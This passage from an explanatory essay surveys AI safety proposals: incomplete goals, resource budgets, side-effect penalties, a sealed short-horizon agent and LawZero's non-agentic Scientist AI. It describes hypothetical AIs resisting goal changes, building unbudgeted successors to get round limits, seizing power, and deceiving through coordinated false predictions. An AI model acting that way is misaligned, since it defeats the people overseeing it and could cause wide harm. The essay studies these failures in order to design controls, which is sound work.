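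*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models Yudkowsky's kind of worry mathematically. People value several features of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them, but the AI's goal includes only some of these features. In the paper's example, a website recommends content, and people value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The resource limit is that the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100.

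Suppose the AI's goal mentions only revenue and engagement, and nothing can fall below zero. The table shows how the website might change.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first the AI makes things better, which could easily persuade people to leave it running, but they end up worse off than when they started.

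Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI reaches a final state, every feature missing from its goal is at its lowest possible level. They also prove that people can end up worse off than any limit they care to name, under two conditions:

- Trade-offs eventually stop being worthwhile. If the AI changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or unacceptable. Diminishing returns on every feature can be enough to ensure this.
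- At least one missing feature can fall far enough to outweigh all the gains elsewhere.

The website met only the first condition, since diversity and well-being stopped falling at zero. The second condition helps show which omissions matter. Leaving out the air would be a disaster, while leaving out the craters on Mercury would do little harm because few people would mind much if they disappeared.

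Logarithms don't solve this problem, because the proofs allow any smooth way of combining the features in the goal, as long as more of each is better. An AI that valued intelligence and life would set aside a tenth of its resources for life, but it could still take whatever people needed for freedom, privacy or music. The model assumes that all these things compete for resources. The loss would be smaller if looking after life also protected some of them.

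In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues that people can't write down their values as rules, so an AI should learn them statistically. His AI would judge the future by the values people hold at a different time, so it would gain nothing by making them easier to please. Hibbard's politics are somewhat libertarian, but he admits that his design is "collectivist and intrusive". People would give up a lot of privacy to an AI that had to learn what everyone cares about.

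Another option is to keep changing an incomplete goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest telling the AI to improve the features that would benefit people most for the resources used, and updating the list as the world changes. On the website, people would start with revenue and engagement, then stop the AI when all four features reached 5.

This works only if the AI doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere when they change its goal. An intelligence explosion might happen too fast for people to react, and an AI that wanted to keep its current goal would have a reason to interfere. The developer would also have to give up speed, which is hard to do if its rivals don't.

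### A budget of space, time and energy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest stopping the AI from changing anything its goal doesn't mention. Any progress toward the goal would then be a real improvement. They accept that this is difficult without a full list of what the AI must leave alone.

Özkural proposes simpler limits. Designers would confine the AI to a precise region of space and time and give it a fixed amount of energy. It would stop when it used up this budget and wait for a new command, which would make it *semi-autonomous*. He imagines such AIs running farms, power supplies and whole cities.

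The limit needs to be part of the AI's goal. An external limit is just an obstacle to an AI whose only goal is more intelligence. But if the AI's score counts only what it achieves with its first 100 units of resources, a 101st unit would add nothing to its score. It also wouldn't expand to check whether it had finished, as Bostrom's paperclip maker might, because any checking would have to use the same 100 units.

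The main objection to a fixed budget is that a limited AI may set off an unlimited process. By the square-root rule used earlier, an AI with 100 units of resources has an intelligence of 10. Suppose it values intelligence anywhere in the world and can use one unit to build a second AI with no budget. If the second AI grows to a million units, its intelligence is 1,000. The first AI has then achieved far more than its budget was supposed to allow, without exceeding it. Gans's paperclip maker might hold back for fear of losing its own resources, but this AI wouldn't mind losing them.

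Designers could count the second AI's resources against the first one's budget. That is easy enough when one AI builds another, but difficult when the connection is less direct. If the first AI publishes a theorem and a company uses it to design a better chip, someone has to decide whether the company's new data centre counts.

Özkural's answer is a rule of *non-interference*. In its strictest form, the AI avoids any physical interaction with other agents. In weaker forms, it avoids damaging them or shortening their lives. He also describes a "prime directive", under which the AI's actions would not change the probability of events around anyone else.

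The strictest form of the rule forbids almost everything useful. Özkural admits that an AI with only this rule would be "quite embarrassed in company", so he would add social instincts, such as attachment to a human role model. He also wants semi-autonomous AIs to help cool the atmosphere, which would interfere with every farmer on Earth. A weaker rule might allow that, but most projects of that size would shorten someone's life. The AI would have to either abandon such projects or follow another rule about which deaths are acceptable.

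### A penalty for side effects

Designers could instead allow side effects but make the AI pay for them. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to forbid it. Turner's method, *attainable utility preservation*, doesn't need a list of forbidden acts. It gives the AI some extra goals, which can be random, and penalises any change in how well the AI could achieve them. In simplified form, the score for an action *a* is

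$$R(a) - \lambda \times \text{average of } |Q_i(a) - Q_i(\text{nothing})|$$

- R(a) is the reward for the AI's actual task.
- Qᵢ(a) is how well the AI could achieve extra goal number *i* after taking the action, and Qᵢ(nothing) is how well it could achieve that goal after doing nothing.
- λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose an AI can earn 3 points by using its own computer or 10 by seizing a data centre. The first plan changes its ability to achieve the extra goals by 1 on average, and the second by 50. If λ is 0.2, the first plan scores 2.8 and the second scores 0, so the AI leaves the data centre alone. The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so it discourages seizing power as well as breaking things.

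Turner tested the method in small grid worlds and found that agents behaved cautiously even when the extra goals were random. In more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow or die according to simple rules, agents avoided many side effects and still did their assigned tasks well, with little overhead. The results are encouraging, but none of these agents could design a better version of itself. Turner doesn't claim to have a method that reliably stops AIs from seeking power.

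The method would fit poorly with the goal of intelligence. On Legg and Hutter's definition, becoming more intelligent means becoming better at achieving many kinds of goals. If the penalty applied to the AI's own improvements, it would discourage almost exactly what the reward encouraged. The penalty would have little effect if λ were small, and would stop the AI from improving at all if λ were large.

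The penalty also doesn't fully answer the objection about unlimited processes. It measures only what the first AI could achieve, so that AI would incur no penalty for a second AI that left its abilities unchanged, even if the second AI ruined everyone else. The penalty would also discourage large benefits as well as large harms. An AI that could cure a common disease might not do so because the cure would change too much.

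### A locked room and a short horizon

An AI has less reason to start an unlimited process if nothing that happens later can affect its score. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter design an agent around this idea. The agent is sealed in a room with a human operator, who gives it rewards. It tries only to earn as much reward as it can in the current episode, and opening the door ends that episode.

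If the operator leaves the room with plans for an unlimited AI, the agent gains nothing from what happens next, so it has no reason to seek power outside. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent eventually stops seeking outside power and earns rewards at least as well as a human would.

The word "eventually" matters because a young agent might wrongly believe that events outside affect its current reward. One of the paper's assumptions is meant to rule out this mistake in the long run. It holds that a world model with the mistake needs more memory than an accurate one, so an agent that favours models with modest memory needs will come to use an accurate one.

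The agent could still cause a disaster by accident if the operator rewarded an exciting plan and then carried it out. It would also get no feedback from the outside world. It could propose a new drug, but its reward would depend on how promising the proposal looked to the operator in a locked room, not on whether the drug worked.

### A machine that only answers questions

Özkural thinks the simplest solution is to avoid autonomy altogether and build a machine that only answers questions, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous. He says that such a machine has no goals "apart from giving the correct answer", and calls this pure intelligence. He considers it ridiculous to fear that a politician might ask it how to win an election and receive a plan that ends humanity.

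Özkural's exception for correct answers matters because a machine that *wants* its answers to be correct has a reason to favour self-fulfilling ones. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly. Özkural's machine would be safe only if it gave accurate answers without wanting anything, including accuracy.

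LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build such a machine. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the idea, describing a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting on it. It is meant to help human scientists, check the actions of other AIs, and help people build more intelligent AIs safely.

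At its centre is a *Predictor*, which takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's design has three main safeguards:

1. Before training, the developers separate facts from things that people have said. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, the Predictor would learn that many people say so, without having to learn that it is true. This is also meant to stop it from copying the ambitions and lies in human writing.
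2. Training rewards the Predictor only for how well it fits a fixed set of data. What happens after it makes a prediction never affects the current round of training, so it would gain nothing by making Brazil lose.
3. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much harm the answer might do. Suppose someone asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor may put the chance at 55%, but if it also finds a 30% chance that saying so would cause serious harm, the system gives no answer.

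The second safeguard separates the Predictor from Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, which chooses actions that make its observations easy to predict. The Predictor also has no curiosity. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, imagine two theories that fit all past observations equally well. A knowledge-seeking agent would look for an experiment to decide between them. The Scientist AI would only average their predictions. If one theory gave an event an 80% chance and the other gave it 20%, it would answer 50%. Because it lacks curiosity, it wouldn't torture anyone to measure their tolerance for pain, but it wouldn't look for cures either.

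### How strong is the safety argument?

In July 2026, LawZero published a mathematical argument for the Predictor's safety. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, reason that pursuing a complicated harmful plan would take many coordinated false answers. The Predictor would have to keep underestimating the danger, in ways that fitted together. Hardly any possible predictors would do this by chance, and nothing in the training rewards it. They prove that

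$$\text{chance of a dangerous Predictor} \leq C \times R$$

Possible predictors are first grouped by how accurately they fit the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

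How reassuring the formula is depends on R and C, and nobody has measured either for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a coordinated deception needs so many things to go wrong together, and that C should be small because training never rewards harmful consequences. The argument about C is weaker, because training might accidentally favour dangerous predictors if some feature that improved accuracy also helped with deception.

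Their result doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing, from deliberate misuse, or from interactions between Predictors. It also doesn't show that the data contain enough information to recognise every danger. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system that also needs partly independent checks.

So far the evidence is mostly theoretical. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way and that they plan to test each component at increasing scales. An experiment on LawZero's research page addresses a separate question, whether ordinary language models can tell when researchers have disturbed their internal activity. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Canada and Germany have promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars,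 according to LawZero (2026), which makes money less of an obstacle than it was. But a Scientist AI as large as the leading models would cost billions.

### What the critics say

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the problem of unlimited processes again. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the answer might include building an AI agent to do it. The Scientist AI would have no goal of getting anyone to follow this advice, but someone might. LawZero would presumably reply that the system checks each answer for harm before releasing it. That check should catch an obviously dangerous plan, but it is less likely to catch a useful discovery that makes dangerous AI slightly easier to build, because no single answer would do much harm.

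The same critic doubts that a system can learn how the world works without acting on it. Ice cream sales and drownings rise together, and you can't tell from data about those two alone whether one causes the other or hot weather causes both, but you could find out with an experiment. Readers replied that there are other clues, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they say what causes what. The critic answered that a system relying on such clues would only be an index of human knowledge.

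This seems too harsh. The training data can include the results of past experiments, and Bengio and colleagues think the system could suggest new ones. But people would have to carry them out, so the system's progress would depend on how fast they worked. A rival that ran its own experiments might well learn faster.

Bengio told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that the Scientist AI might be more capable than today's models, since its training focuses on what is true. Wiblin was sceptical because, if that were true, the leading companies would have more reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to what they already do.

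### Putting the goal back

A machine without goals can't do things for people, and many customers want AIs that can. Bengio told Wiblin that his next step is to build an agent from the Predictor. The system would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, and choose what to do based on those estimates. He expects that similar mathematics will guarantee the agent's safety. The July paper doesn't provide that guarantee, because it leaves agents built on the Predictor for other work.

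The same method would work for almost any goal. Someone who wanted an intelligence maximiser could remove the safety check, ask the Predictor which action would lead to the most intelligence, and have a simple program carry it out. The combined system would behave as if it wanted intelligence for its own sake, even though the Predictor would still have no goals.

Bengio accepts that someone who wanted AIs to replace humanity could do something like this. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably even more likely than an accidental loss of control. He therefore wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, to share its benefits and not to use it to dominate each other.
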